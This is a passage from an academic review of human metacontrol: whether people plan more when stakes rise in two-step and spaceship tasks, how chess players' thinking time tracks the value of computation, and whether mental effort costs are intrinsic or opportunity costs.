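Even if habits don't depend on an outcome's value, an agent may weigh costs and benefits when deciding whether to suppress them. Eder and Dignath (2019) argue in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* that this explains why devaluation sometimes stops a habitual response and sometimes doesn't. They focus on experiments in which an animal learns separately that a sound predicts sugar and that pressing a lever earns it. The sound later makes the animal press more, although the sound and lever pressing have never occurred together.

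Making rats ill after they drink the sugar solution often leaves this effect of the sound intact. But a rat can stop drinking before the devaluation is complete. When Colwill and Rescorla put the solution directly into the rats' mouths during the illness training, the sound no longer increased pressing. Eder and Dignath found a similar loss of the effect in people after making a drink taste bad, and concluded that only a strong devaluation makes the response worth suppressing.

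They explain this with an existing theory in which the brain sets the strength of control by

expected value of control = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome) − cost of control

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and the cost rises with the strength of control. Suppose suppressing a response costs 0.5. If the response now leads to something only 0.2 worse than the alternative, the agent does better to let it happen. If the result is 3 worse, control is worth its cost. The habit is the same in both cases.

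Eder and Dignath concede that they devised this explanation after the results were in, but it makes a new prediction that the response should return even after a strong devaluation if a task makes control more effortful. A simpler explanation for persistence after a weak devaluation is that the animal or person still wants the outcome. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that inadequate devaluation can lead researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

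If Eder and Dignath are right, habits could still be value-free even if stakes affect persistence, because higher stakes would also justify more control over habits. The same reasoning could apply to a chunk if the agent notices in time that the chunk is running. It does not apply to Garrett and colleagues' planner, which expects a good pellet and so has no reason to suppress anything.

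## Whether people plan more when the stakes rise

On the value-of-computation view, larger rewards should make people plan more, but only in tasks where planning earns more than relying on cached values. Testing this requires one task where planning has that advantage and one where it doesn't. Kool and colleagues identified such a pair in their 2016 simulations, the spaceship task and the original two-step task, and then checked whether real players' earnings differed in the same way. They recruited 406 people online, gave each person 125 trials of one of the tasks, and analyzed the 381 who had answered in time on at least 80% of trials.

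In the spaceship task, participants' planning weight w correlated with their earnings at 0.55. On a line fitted to the results, a purely model-free player earns 0.58 points a trial and a pure planner earns 1.25. In the original task the correlation was 0.10, too weak to distinguish from zero, and the fitted line is almost flat, rising by only 0.002 from 0.52 between the model-free player and the planner. General carefulness could explain some of the 0.55, since careful people may both plan more and make fewer slips, but it should then have produced a correlation in the original task too.

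Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations of the original task's features and their five changes. Any single change made little difference to how much the task rewarded planning, and the version with all five rewarded it far more than any version with four. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) had also found no advantage to planning in the original task. A model-free agent and a planner, each tuned to do as well as it could, earned the same. The planner does earn more in that paper's redesigned task, where one second screen has an 80% chance of giving a reward, the other has a 20% chance, and the two chances swap from time to time. Kool and colleagues found that this advantage is large only for agents that learn slowly and choose consistently, and they worry that people could learn to anticipate the swaps.

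The missing payoff may explain why earlier experimenters could make people plan less on the original task but almost never more. They reduced planning by, for instance, giving people something else to remember or putting them under stress. Only one experiment, which used a drug that acts on dopamine, had increased it.

People planned more on the spaceship task without any prompting, with a median w of 0.48 compared with 0.27 on the original task. But the spaceship task also has deterministic transitions and sometimes takes points away, and either feature could lead people to plan whether or not planning earned them more points. A better test changes the reward within a single task.

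### The 2017 experiments

*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* reports two experiments of this kind. In one, 98 people played the spaceship task, and a cue at the start of each trial told them whether their points would count once or five times. The program picked the stakes at random. Setting them for a whole block would test something different, because it would also change what the player's time is worth. In the other experiment, 100 people played the original task with the same multiplier. High stakes increased planning in the spaceship task but had no reliable effect on it in the original.

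Without the second experiment, the simple rule "concentrate whenever a big prize appears" would explain the first. Someone who follows that rule would plan harder in the original task too, but someone who weighs the benefit of planning against the effort would not. In the 2016 data, after a correction for how generous each participant's payoffs happened to be, full planning was worth 0.51 points a trial in the spaceship task and 0.01 in the original. Suppose the effort of planning is equivalent to losing 1 point. At low stakes, planning isn't worth the effort in either task. Multiplying the rewards by five raises the benefit to 2.55 points in the spaceship task, which is more than the effort, but only to 0.05 in the original.

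The two results also bear on the other models of metacontrol. The reliability view predicts no change in either task. The 2011 rule compares the value of perfect information with average reward, and Kool and colleagues say that it can't immediately explain the effect of stakes. It could if people multiplied their cached values by five on high-stakes trials, because the value of information would then rise fivefold while average reward, which covers both kinds of trial, would hardly change. But the rule assumes that planning always gives the right answer, so it would then predict more planning in the original task too. To explain both results, a model has to include how well planning works in the task at hand, as the strategy-level account of Kool and colleagues does. These experiments can't show whether people learn that from experience or work it out afresh.

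The theory still has difficulty explaining why people plan to some extent in the original task, where planning earns them nothing. The 2016 paper suggests two explanations. The one that fits better is that long training on the transitions may lead participants to assume they are supposed to use them. The other is that participants bring a belief from everyday life that planning is worthwhile, but people with that belief should have planned more when offered five times the money.

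### Allowing every parameter to change

High stakes might also change people's choices in ways other than planning, for example by making them learn faster or stop pressing keys at random. If only w can differ between high and low stakes, the model has to represent any such change as a change in planning. The supplement to the 2017 paper therefore reports a refit with separate high-stakes and low-stakes values for all six parameters. The two that matter here are w and β, which measures how reliably a person picks the option with the higher value. The effect size in the table is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people.

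| | Median, low stakes | Median, high stakes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceship task, β | 0.79 | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| Spaceship task, w | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Original task, β | 3.35 | 3.57 | 0.40 |
| Original task, w | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Choices became less random in both tasks. If one ship's blended value is 2 higher than the other's, raising β from 0.79 to 1.04 raises the probability of choosing it from 83% to 89%. The drop in randomness means that participants in the original task had noticed the cue and cared about it, so inattention to the stakes can't be why their planning didn't increase. In the spaceship task, w rose even though the model allowed the whole effect to be attributed to β. No other parameter changed reliably in either task.

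In the last row of the table, the median w nearly doubled even though the effect size is close to zero. Fitted weights in the original task vary widely, and they did not all move in the same direction. The 75th percentile fell from 0.83 to 0.66. The difference between the two experiments was statistically significant, which is better evidence that they differ than a significant result in only one of them would be. But a sample of 100 would miss a true effect of 0.2 about half the time, so it is safer to conclude that stakes matter less in the original task, not that they don't matter at all.

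A simpler analysis led to the same conclusion. It measures how much the last payoff affects whether people return to the same planet, regardless of which pair of ships is on the screen. This effect was stronger on high-stakes trials of the spaceship task. The corresponding measure of model-free learning did not fall, as it would be expected to if planning gained influence at its expense. This doesn't settle whether there is such a trade-off, because in simulations the analysis detected the change in model-free learning only 9% of the time, compared with 99% for the change in planning.

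### Replications

The largest replication is *Incentives Boost Model-Based Control Across a Range of Severity* (Patzelt, Kool and colleagues, 2018). Its 839 online participants each completed 200 trials of the spaceship task, and w was clearly higher when the stakes were high. They also filled in 19 questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms and traits. Many of these symptoms and traits were associated with less planning overall, but none with a failure to respond to stakes. People who scored high on sensation seeking planned less than others at low stakes, but not at high stakes. Presumably they could plan all along and did so when it was worth more to them, as a cost-benefit theory would predict.

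Bolenz, Profitt and colleagues (2022), in *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, found the effect in two more samples, of 126 and 205 people. Their participants also earned more at high stakes, even before the multiplier was applied. In the second sample, they beat the average available payoff by 0.31 pieces of treasure per trial at high stakes and 0.18 at low stakes. Some people in the first sample had already appeared in an earlier paper.

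Bolenz and colleagues mainly asked about need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying hard thinking. If people with this trait find planning less unpleasant, they should plan even when little is at stake, and a larger reward should change their behavior less. The study found no such relationship. The correlations between the trait and the effect of stakes ranged from 0.00 to 0.12, and the statistical analysis favored no link. In the second sample, people who enjoy thinking did plan more, but the evidence for this was strong only at high stakes, where a dislike of effort should matter least. This counts somewhat against the idea that the effect of stakes reveals how much a person dislikes effort. However, most of these students scored fairly high on the trait, and the difference between two noisy estimates of w is a poor measure of any one person.

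The effect of stakes on planning varies with age, both early and late in life. *Metacontrol of decision-making strategies in human aging* (Bolenz, Kool and colleagues, 2019) compared 62 adults aged 18 to 30 with 62 aged 57 to 80. It also made planning harder in some blocks by having one pair of ships swap destinations every 6 to 14 trials, so participants had to keep updating their picture of the routes. Across both groups, people planned more at high stakes and less in the unstable blocks, so they responded to the difficulty of planning as well as to its benefit. Both responses were weaker in the older group. The effect of stakes, and its weakness in older people, remained when every parameter could vary.

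Older participants were slower to learn that the ships had changed course, and Bolenz and colleagues conclude that older people plan less because of limited ability. A person who often loses track of the ships gains less from planning, so they might not plan harder for a bigger prize even if they weigh the effort against the benefit correctly. However, the age difference also appeared among 26 younger and 26 older people who had earned similar amounts, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

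Smid, Ganesan and colleagues (2023), in *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood*, tested 69 children aged 6 to 13 and found that, as a group, they did not plan more when the stakes were higher. This was consistent with the researchers' earlier result in a similar age range. Nearly all the children (96%) could say which ship went to which planet, and the older ones planned more than the younger ones. Their response to stakes varied a lot from child to child but did not grow with age. Children therefore seem to learn to plan before they learn to save planning for larger rewards. If so, weighing effort against reward isn't simply part of being able to plan.

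### When higher stakes made no difference

*Model-based prioritization for acquiring protection* (Tashjian, Wise and Mobbs, 2022) provides the main evidence against the finding, from three preregistered experiments with 200 people in each. The experiments kept the structure of the spaceship task but sent participants through a forest to visit gnomes and elves. In one version, the creatures gave participants shields against a dragon's flames. On a low-stakes trial, the dragon breathed nine flames and two shields blocked two of them. On a high-stakes trial, it breathed 45 and two shields blocked ten. Each participant also played a second version, which differed between experiments.

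| Experiment | Second version | Trials per version | Did high stakes increase planning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sacks for carrying coins | 100 | No |
| 2 | Coins | 200 | Yes, mainly in the coin version |
| 3 | Flames to avoid | 200 | No |

In every version, people who planned more also did better, so a cost-benefit theory predicts that higher stakes will increase planning in all of them. One possible explanation for the missing effect is that people were already planning about as much as they could. This is somewhat plausible for the shields, where w averaged between 0.72 and 0.76, but not for the flames, where it averaged 0.54. Another is that people need time to learn that planning more helps. In the first experiment, Tashjian and colleagues found signs of a stakes effect toward the end of the task, though they only looked for it after the main result came out negative. The third experiment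 was twice as long and still showed no stakes effect.

The finding held up in the coin version, which is the closest to the spaceship task. The positive replications also use versions of the spaceship task in which people collect treasure. So the effect seems fairly dependable when people are winning points and doubtful when they are limiting a loss. The theory doesn't predict this difference, because avoiding a loss of five points should justify as much planning as gaining five.

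### Whether the tasks measure planning

A more basic objection is that a high w may not come from planning. Akam and colleagues showed that an agent can imitate a planner by treating the last outcome as a cue. In the spaceship task, such an agent might learn through practice to choose a particular ship from the second pair whenever the red planet has just given a large reward. It can then follow this rule without considering where the ship goes. If high stakes lead people to apply such rules more carefully, w would rise without any increase in planning.

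The spaceship task makes such rules harder to use. Its payoffs are numbers that drift at random, so whether 4 points on the red planet is good depends on what the purple planet was last worth. A player relying on rules would need them for many combinations of payoffs, while a planner only has to remember the two planets' latest payoffs and where four ships go. In the Akam version, each planet is either good or bad for a while, so a few rules would be enough.

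However, the raw choices in the 2016 study are puzzling. After a win, participants who then saw the other pair of ships returned to the winning planet less often than even a purely model-free agent did in simulation, yet the fitted model gave them a substantial planning weight. Kool and colleagues suspect that people forget, because they have six things to keep track of and may not have seen the other pair for several trials. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for planning depends heavily on the fitted model, which has no term for forgetting.

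Hare and Feher da Silva's objection, that a confused planner can look partly model-free, matters less for the spaceship task, which has fixed routes that participants practice before they start, than for the original task. There, the lack of a stakes effect is supposed to show that people don't bother to plan when planning doesn't increase their reward. But if many participants misunderstood the rare transitions, trying harder would only have produced more confused planning, and w need not have risen.

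The two 2017 experiments therefore differ in difficulty as well as in whether planning earns more reward. A cleaner comparison would keep the ships and their fixed routes and change only the rewards so that planning earned nothing extra, as Kool and colleagues did in their 2018 work on longer plans. If high stakes still had no effect, confusion about rare transitions could not be the reason.

### Attention and planning

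Rewards can improve performance even on tasks that require no planning. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, people doing a Stroop task responded faster as the reward for correct answers grew, and more slowly and accurately as the penalty for errors grew. High stakes might similarly improve performance in the spaceship task simply by making people more attentive.

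If higher stakes only made people more attentive, their choices should become less random but w should stay the same. This happened in the original task in 2017, but not in the spaceship task. *Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users* (Ramakrishnan, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) used the spaceship task to compare 47 people who drank at least several times a month with 34 who drank rarely or never. High stakes made both groups' choices less random, but only the second group planned more. People can apparently choose more carefully without planning more, even in a task where planning increases their reward.

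The comparison is small, and the groups differed in age. Twelve of the drinkers were over 40 and none of the non-drinkers were, which matters because stakes have a weaker effect in older adults. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report, however, that age did not correlate significantly with the fitted parameters in their sample. Whatever the drinkers lacked also had little effect on their earnings, which were about the same as the non-drinkers'.

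Attention and planning are hard to separate fully when a plan is only one step long. To plan, a participant recalls which planet is paying better and which of the two ships goes there. Someone who pays closer attention will recall both more reliably, and so will tend to get a higher fitted w. In the third experiment by Tashjian and colleagues, people took longer over their first choice at high stakes without planning any more, so extra time alone doesn't raise w. But the spaceship experiments can't show whether a higher w comes from deciding to plan on more trials or from making fewer memory errors when planning.

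### Very large incentives

Even the high stakes in these experiments were small. Participants in the study by Patzelt and colleagues received $20 plus a performance bonus of $0.48 to $1.11. If people weigh effort against reward, much larger sums should have a much larger effect.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of higher stakes on reasoning in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, such as those where people tend to ignore how common something is or accept the first answer that comes to mind. Some students could earn more than a month's income for a correct answer. These students took about 40% longer than those on ordinary laboratory pay, but their answers were at best slightly better.

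The extra time suggests that the students did respond to the stakes and expected further thought to help. Thinking longer mostly didn't help, probably because they were applying the wrong method and more of the same reasoning led to the same answer. In the spaceship task, by contrast, the experimenters had taught players the routes, so the players only had to use what they knew. The increase in w is therefore evidence that larger rewards lead people to use a form of planning they have already mastered. It gives little reason to expect higher stakes to help someone who doesn't know how to solve the problem.

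## Whether thinking time follows the benefit of thinking

A rewards multiplier changes the benefit of planning without changing the problem. Outside the laboratory, the benefit varies mostly because thinking improves some choices more than others. In chess, thinking helps little when there is one obvious recapture, but it can help a great deal when a player is about to walk into a mating attack, even though the stakes of the game are the same. On the value-of-computation view, players should think for longer in the second case. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, using more than 12 million games from the chess server Lichess.

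Each player on Lichess has a clock that runs down while they choose a move, and a player who runs out of time loses. Lichess records the time spent on every move. Russek and colleagues analyzed 519 million moves from 2019, played under 11 standard time limits. They left out each player's first seven moves because players often decide on their openings in advance.

### The benefit of computation in a chess position

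To measure the benefit of thinking, Russek and colleagues needed to know what a player would do without it. They used the chess program Stockfish as a stand-in. A search one move deep represents a quick glance, and a search to depth 15, at which Stockfish plays better than a grandmaster, represents the truth. They converted Stockfish's evaluations into U, the player's chance of winning. The benefit of computation is then

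ΔU = U_deep(best move) − U_deep(move the shallow search prefers)

The shallow search only picks a move, while the deep search picks its own move and evaluates both. In one of their positions, the shallow search picks a pawn capture with Black's queen. This takes the queen away from Black's king, so White can sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. The deep search instead picks a queen move that offers an exchange of queens and prevents the attack. Suppose the deep search estimates Black's chance of winning as 0.45 after the exchange offer and 0.05 after the capture. The benefit of computation is the difference, 0.40. In another position, both searches choose the same rook capture, so the benefit is zero.

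Under all 11 time limits, players spent more time on positions where thinking had a higher benefit. In a one-minute game, they spent about 0.67 seconds more on average when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In a ten-minute game, the difference was about 6.7 seconds. Both differences are roughly 1.1% of the starting time.

Thinking time is a concave function of the benefit, rising more slowly as the benefit grows. The square root of the benefit predicted move times better than the benefit itself. On a square-root curve, a position with four times the benefit gets twice the extra time.

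Stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to the benefit of thinking, though the difference was modest. That difference could have been an artifact if Stockfish's first choice resembles a strong player's first impression more than a weak player's. Russek and colleagues repeated the analysis with a program trained to imitate lower-rated players, and the difference remained.

### Thinking that turns out to be unnecessary

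A player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. They treated the deep value of each of five candidate moves as uncertain, with a bell-shaped distribution centered on the shallow estimate. The expected benefit is the improvement averaged over all the values a deep search might find.

For example, suppose a player has only two candidate moves, A and B. The shallow search gives A a value of 0.50 and B a value of 0.48, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15. The expected benefit of thinking is about 0.06, because B could easily turn out to be better. If the deep search then gives A 0.60 and B 0.33, the actual benefit is zero, since the player would have chosen A anyway. If B's shallow value had been 0.20, with the same uncertainty, the expected benefit would have been only 0.004.

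The expected benefit predicted move times better than the actual benefit did. Even in positions where the actual benefit was zero, players thought longer when the expected benefit was higher, as the value-of-computation view predicts.

This measure still relies on some hindsight, because the standard deviation for each move is the gap between its shallow and deep values, which the player doesn't know in advance. Russek and colleagues suggest that people could learn to use features of the position to predict how unreliable a first impression is. The chess player would then resemble Lieder and Griffiths' learner, who predicts the value of a strategy from features of the problem.

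### The cost of time on the clock

In models that use average reward as the cost of time, such as that of Keramati and colleagues, the cost rises in proportion to the time spent. A chess player has a different aim, which is to win before the clock runs out. Russek and colleagues therefore estimated the cost from the games themselves. They grouped moves by the time left, T, and the position's value, U, and calculated V(T, U), the share of moves in each group after which the player went on to win. The cost of thinking for t seconds is

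c(t) = V(T, U) − V(T − t, U)

If players in an even position win half their games with 60 seconds left and 47% with 50 seconds left, thinking for those ten seconds lowers the probability of winning by 0.03. The two players' clocks tend to run down together, so Russek and colleagues used only moves where the opponent had at least a minute left, or at least 30 seconds in one-minute games.

The cost rose faster than the time spent, and it depended on how much time the player had left. A simple formula with both properties is c(t) = a(t/T)^b, where b is greater than 1. Thinking is then worthwhile for at most

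t_max = T (ΔU/a)^(1/b)

With a = 4, b = 2 and 100 seconds left, a benefit of 0.01 justifies 5 seconds of thought and a benefit of 0.04 justifies 10. With 200 seconds left, both times double. A cost of this kind therefore explains why thinking time levels off as the benefit rises, and why players think longer in longer games. Russek and colleagues found the same two patterns when they calculated the best thinking times from the measured costs.

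But the calculation can't show whether players think for the right amount of time, because it depends on an estimate of how long a useful computation takes. Russek and colleagues got this estimate by multiplying Stockfish's search times by 20,000, a number they chose freely, so the comparison concerns only the pattern of thinking times.

Even the pattern of players' thinking times differs from the best policy in some respects. Under the best policy, players would move faster as the clock runs down, but real players were slowest in the middle of their time and responded less to the time remaining. They also moved at different speeds in different kinds of game even when the time left, the position's value and the benefit of thinking were the same, which would not happen under the best policy. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may store an average thinking time for each kind of game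 and reuse it. If so, the mismatch is evidence that players use a learned rule for when to think, rather than a fresh calculation at each move.

### Other explanations for the chess results

The chess study is correlational, and positions where first impressions mislead are probably also difficult in other ways. In many tasks, people respond more slowly to difficult choices, and their response times often level off in a similar way. Russek and colleagues reply that difficulty alone doesn't explain why players' thinking times depend on the time limit. But a player who slows down for hard positions and hurries in short games might produce much the same pattern without weighing the benefit of more thought against the time it takes.

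A player may also discover the benefit of thinking longer only after starting to think. Black might be about to take the pawn, notice the rook sacrifice and spend ten more seconds finding a defense. The move would take a long time even though Black had not judged in advance that the position needed long thought. This is compatible with a theory in which the agent decides after each step whether to continue, but the study treats thinking as a single step that reveals everything.

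Stockfish is a further source of doubt because even its shallow search uses a trained neural network to judge positions. Its "unplanned" move therefore reflects a great deal of stored knowledge that a human player may not have. The main results held when Russek and colleagues used other engines and other ways of estimating the benefit, so the average pattern probably isn't peculiar to Stockfish, but these checks don't show how a person chooses without planning. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review that shares three authors with the chess study, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nobody yet has a theory of the steps by which people plan in chess.

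### Planning only as far as necessary

With smaller puzzles, researchers can specify how much planning a problem requires. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, had people trace a path on a phone screen through all the gems in a grid without crossing any point twice. Participants had 60 seconds for each problem and earned more points the faster they solved it. They could backtrack, but this took time.

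Always going to the nearest gem solves some problems but leads to a dead end in others, where a person has to plan a path through several gems at once. Eluchans and colleagues wrote eight versions of a planner, which looked from one to eight gems ahead, and defined a problem's depth as the smallest number of gems the planner had to look ahead to solve it. They compared the planners with 65 people, counting the gems each person collected before first backtracking.

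For each of the eight depths, the planner that looked just far enough ahead was most often the best fit to people's behavior. Across all 90 problems, a planner that adjusted its depth this way also fitted better than any planner with a fixed depth. The evidence was weaker when Eluchans and colleagues allowed the planners to make random moves. The adjustable planner then fitted people's behavior no better than one that always looked eight gems ahead.

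People might match their planning to the problem without estimating the benefit of planning. They could look one gem ahead, then two, and stop as soon as they found a path that seemed to work. Eluchans and colleagues consider this possibility and the possibility that people judge the necessary depth from a first impression of the grid. They also found that the time people spent viewing a problem didn't vary significantly with its depth. If people had worked out the whole plan before moving, deeper problems should have taken more viewing time, so some of the planning may have happened after they started moving.

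Half the problems had red gems, which doubled the points, but the pattern was the same for red and blue gems. This is weak evidence against an effect of stakes, because the points depended on the time left, so doubling them also doubled the points lost with every second spent thinking. Looking further ahead than necessary would not have helped in either case. The sample was also selected, because the analysis included only those of the 160 people recruited who had attempted at least 80 problems.

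### Recording planning as clicks

The time a person spends on a choice doesn't reveal what they were thinking about, and many different plans can lead to the same action. Researchers can address this by having people click to reveal hidden payoffs, as in the route problems of Jain and colleagues. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* explains that the method comes from research on how people choose between options such as apartments. Four further experiments used it to compare people's planning with an optimal policy.

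In the first, 95 people chose a three-step route for a cartoon spider through a web. Each of the web's 16 locations held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Participants could click to reveal these values, starting near the spider and working outward, but each click caused a three-second delay. They could stop clicking and move at any time. The experimenters treated each click as a computation in a metalevel decision process and calculated the optimal policy.

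That policy mostly explores whichever route looks best so far. It stops mainly when the best route is far enough ahead of the next best, though it is also more likely to stop when the best route is good in itself. People behaved similarly. About 82% of their clicks continued a route that was the best or tied for best, compared with 52% for random clicking. They earned 4.94 points more per trial than random clicking would have, and only 0.92 less than the best possible score for the same number of clicks.

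People's decisions to stop were further from the optimum. In a statistical model of those decisions, the best route's lead had an effect of 1.68 for people and 4.64 for the optimal policy. The effects of the best route's own value were much closer, at 0.82 and 0.99. General carelessness should have weakened both effects, so people seem to have given too little weight to the lead in particular. They may have stopped too early when two routes were close, or kept clicking after one was clearly ahead.

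The second experiment placed the largest gains and losses at either the start or the end of each route. When they were at the start, the best policy was to check the first step of every route before going further. When they were at the end, it was to follow one route all the way before trying another. People changed the order of their clicks accordingly, which a fixed habit of exploring the most promising route would not have produced.

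In the third experiment, participants could click anywhere. When the largest values were at the end of the routes, people usually checked the end first, as the optimal policy does. When large values were equally likely everywhere, they still preferred to start near the spider, although the first and second steps were equally informative. In this condition, 92% of their clicks followed on from a location they had already revealed, compared with 76% for the optimal policy. This preference reduced their performance only slightly. People showed the same preference in the fourth experiment, where they planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices, but they departed from it more often when doing so was more valuable.

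The optimal policy predicted people's clicks better than combinations of simpler rules in seven of the eight settings. A rule that valued each click as if it were the last did poorly at both earning points and predicting people's clicks. People therefore seem able to account for computations that are useful only in combination, like the tornado simulations.

These results show that people can be selective about what to compute, at least after practice with immediate feedback. They are less informative about ordinary planning, in which people have to remember what they have already worked out. The display recorded this for participants, and having to click may itself have changed how they planned. Participants also had no familiar route to fall back on, so the experiments don't show when people plan instead of acting on cached values.

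### Too much time on near-ties

There is also direct evidence that people allocate their thinking time badly. If two options are almost equally good, choosing the worse one loses little, so a person with limited time should decide quickly and save the time for choices that matter more. Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, found that people instead spent too long on problems where the options differed little in reward, and didn't respond to incentives to spend their time elsewhere. When the experimenters cut off decisions that were taking too long, people allocated their time better. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that people could have used their time more efficiently.

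But long decisions about near-ties are not always mistakes, because people don't know at the outset that the options are almost equal, and the evidence favoring either accumulates slowly. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) acknowledge that longer response times for lotteries of similar value seem to conflict with their model of rational timing. Their experiment did support another part of the model, as people decided faster and made more errors when time was more costly.

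What a rational person should do is become less demanding as time passes. After a long look without a clear winner, the options are probably close in value, so it makes sense to settle for weaker evidence. Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, tested this prediction. Twenty-three students watched 100 moving dots, some drifting left, some right and the rest at random. Their pay was proportional to the number of dots moving in the direction they chose, so a near-tie was both hard to judge and unimportant. The amount of evidence required after t seconds should be roughly

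b(t) = 1 / [2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²)]

Here c is the penalty for each second of thinking, σ₀ is how much the options' values vary from trial to trial (7 dots in the experiment), and α is how noisy the evidence is. If α is 14, the person should require half as much evidence after 4 seconds as at the start, and a third as much after 8. Doubling c halves the evidence required throughout.

For most participants, a falling requirement fitted the choices and response times better than a constant one, which predicted too many very long decisions. Bhui concluded that behavior in this task was broadly consistent with optimal timing, although Russek and colleagues cite his paper, along with one by Oud and colleagues, as a challenge to the idea that people balance accuracy against time.

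Bhui's findings and those of Oud and colleagues can both be right. Bhui estimated the cost of time, c, from each person's behavior, so someone who always deliberated too long would get a low estimate of c, and the delay wouldn't count as a mistake. The model's good fit shows that people lower their standards as a decision takes longer, but not that they lower them soon enough. The chess results don't show that players stop soon enough either, because a player who spent twice as long as was worthwhile on every move would still spend more time where the benefit was higher.

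## Whether the cost of mental effort is intrinsic or an opportunity cost

A chess clock makes thinking time costly, but people also tend to avoid hard thinking when there is no clock, so something else must make it costly. This could be an opportunity cost, meaning the rewards lost by not doing something else, or an intrinsic cost that remains even when there is nothing else to do. The two explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of stakes.

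### Effort as a lost opportunity

An older theory explained mental fatigue by saying that thinking uses up a physical resource. Kurzban, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, proposed instead that the mind weighs the costs and benefits of continuing with a task. Some mental processes can serve only one task at a time, so a person filling in a tax form can't use the same attention to plan a holiday. On this view, the feeling of effort reflects the value of the best alternative, and it is useful because it pushes people away from unrewarding tasks.

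Working out the value of every alternative would itself take a lot of thought. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, suggest that the brain instead keeps a running average of reward per unit of time and treats it as the price of time, as in Keramati's model. They pair it with an equally rough estimate of the benefit:

net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

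Controllability here means how much better the best action is than a typical one. If the best action is worth 10 points and a typical one 9, careful choice can gain only about 1 point, and in a rich environment the time spent choosing may be worth more than that. Boureau and colleagues accept that firing neurons uses energy, but argue that even this matters only because the energy could have gone to something else. They also note that their shortcut treats a thought as occupying the whole mind for a while, so it can't measure what we give up for a thought that takes up only part of working memory.

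Agrawal, Mattar, Cohen and Daw (2022) count rest among the alternatives to continuing a task. *Too hard, too easy, or just right?* (Embrey, Mason and Newell, 2024) describes the feeling of effort in this theory as a signal that rest is now worth more than continuing, and boredom as a signal that something more rewarding is available. The theory can therefore explain why people want to stop a demanding task even when they have no other task to do.

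### Effort as a cost in itself

The main evidence for an intrinsic cost is that people avoid demanding tasks even when easier ones take as long and pay the same. In the first experiment of *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010), 43 people repeatedly drew a card from one of two decks. Each card showed a number, and they had to judge either whether it was below five or whether it was even, depending on its color. The color changed between trials 10% of the time in one deck and 90% of the time in the other, so the second deck required much more switching between judgments.

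People chose the easier deck on 68% of trials. They believed the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they weren't trying to finish early. They also weren't only avoiding mistakes, because 14 participants made errors more often on the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said they had never noticed any difference between the decks, and they chose the easier one 71% of the time.

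Mental arithmetic gave the same result. People chose subtraction problems that didn't require carrying a digit 73% of the time, even though each run lasted five minutes whichever problems they chose. Before their first error in a run, when they had no mistakes to react to, they chose the easier problems 62% of the time.

People will also give up money to avoid effort. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (2013) used the N-back task, in which a person watches a stream of items and says whether each one matches the item N places earlier. People were willing to forgo more reward as N grew, even though the time on task was the same. Kool and Botvinick let people divide their time between a demanding task that paid a wage and an easy one that paid nothing. According to Boureau and colleagues, people responded to changes in the wage much as economists expect of workers choosing between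 income and leisure.

A defender of opportunity costs can reply that tasks matched for time and pay can still differ in what they displace, because an easy task leaves some of the mind free for daydreaming or planning lunch and a hard task doesn't. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, consider this reply for the N-back task. If the alternative is mind-wandering, its value is the same whether the person is doing a 2-back or a 3-back, so the opportunity cost should be the same too. The theory can explain the higher cost of the 3-back only by assuming that some capacity remains free for mind-wandering during the task, and that less remains at higher levels of N. This assumption is plausible, but Otto and colleagues worry that it makes the definition of opportunity cost loose enough to fit almost any result.

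### What an intrinsic cost might consist of

In an account by Zénon and colleagues (2019), which Otto and colleagues review, the cost of a decision depends on how far it moves a person from what they were already inclined to do. If p₀(a) is the probability of action a before thinking and p(a) is its probability afterwards, the cost is proportional to

Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / p₀(a)]

The sum is measured in bits. Suppose that, before any thought, the commuter is 90% inclined to turn left at the junction. Becoming certain of the left turn takes log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, while becoming certain of the right turn takes log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. Overriding the usual choice is therefore about 22 times as costly as confirming it, even if the commuter has nothing else to think about.

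*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) gives a different reason for the same kind of penalty. In its model, an agent loses reward for actions that are unlikely under its default behavior, because this penalty makes planning easier to compute. Mental effort could therefore have a cost even if the brain is not short of any resource.

Others look for the cost of mental effort in the brain's chemistry. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, but Otto and colleagues report that about 80% of this goes to maintaining its baseline state. Only the remaining fifth, or about 4% of the body's total, varies with what the brain is doing.

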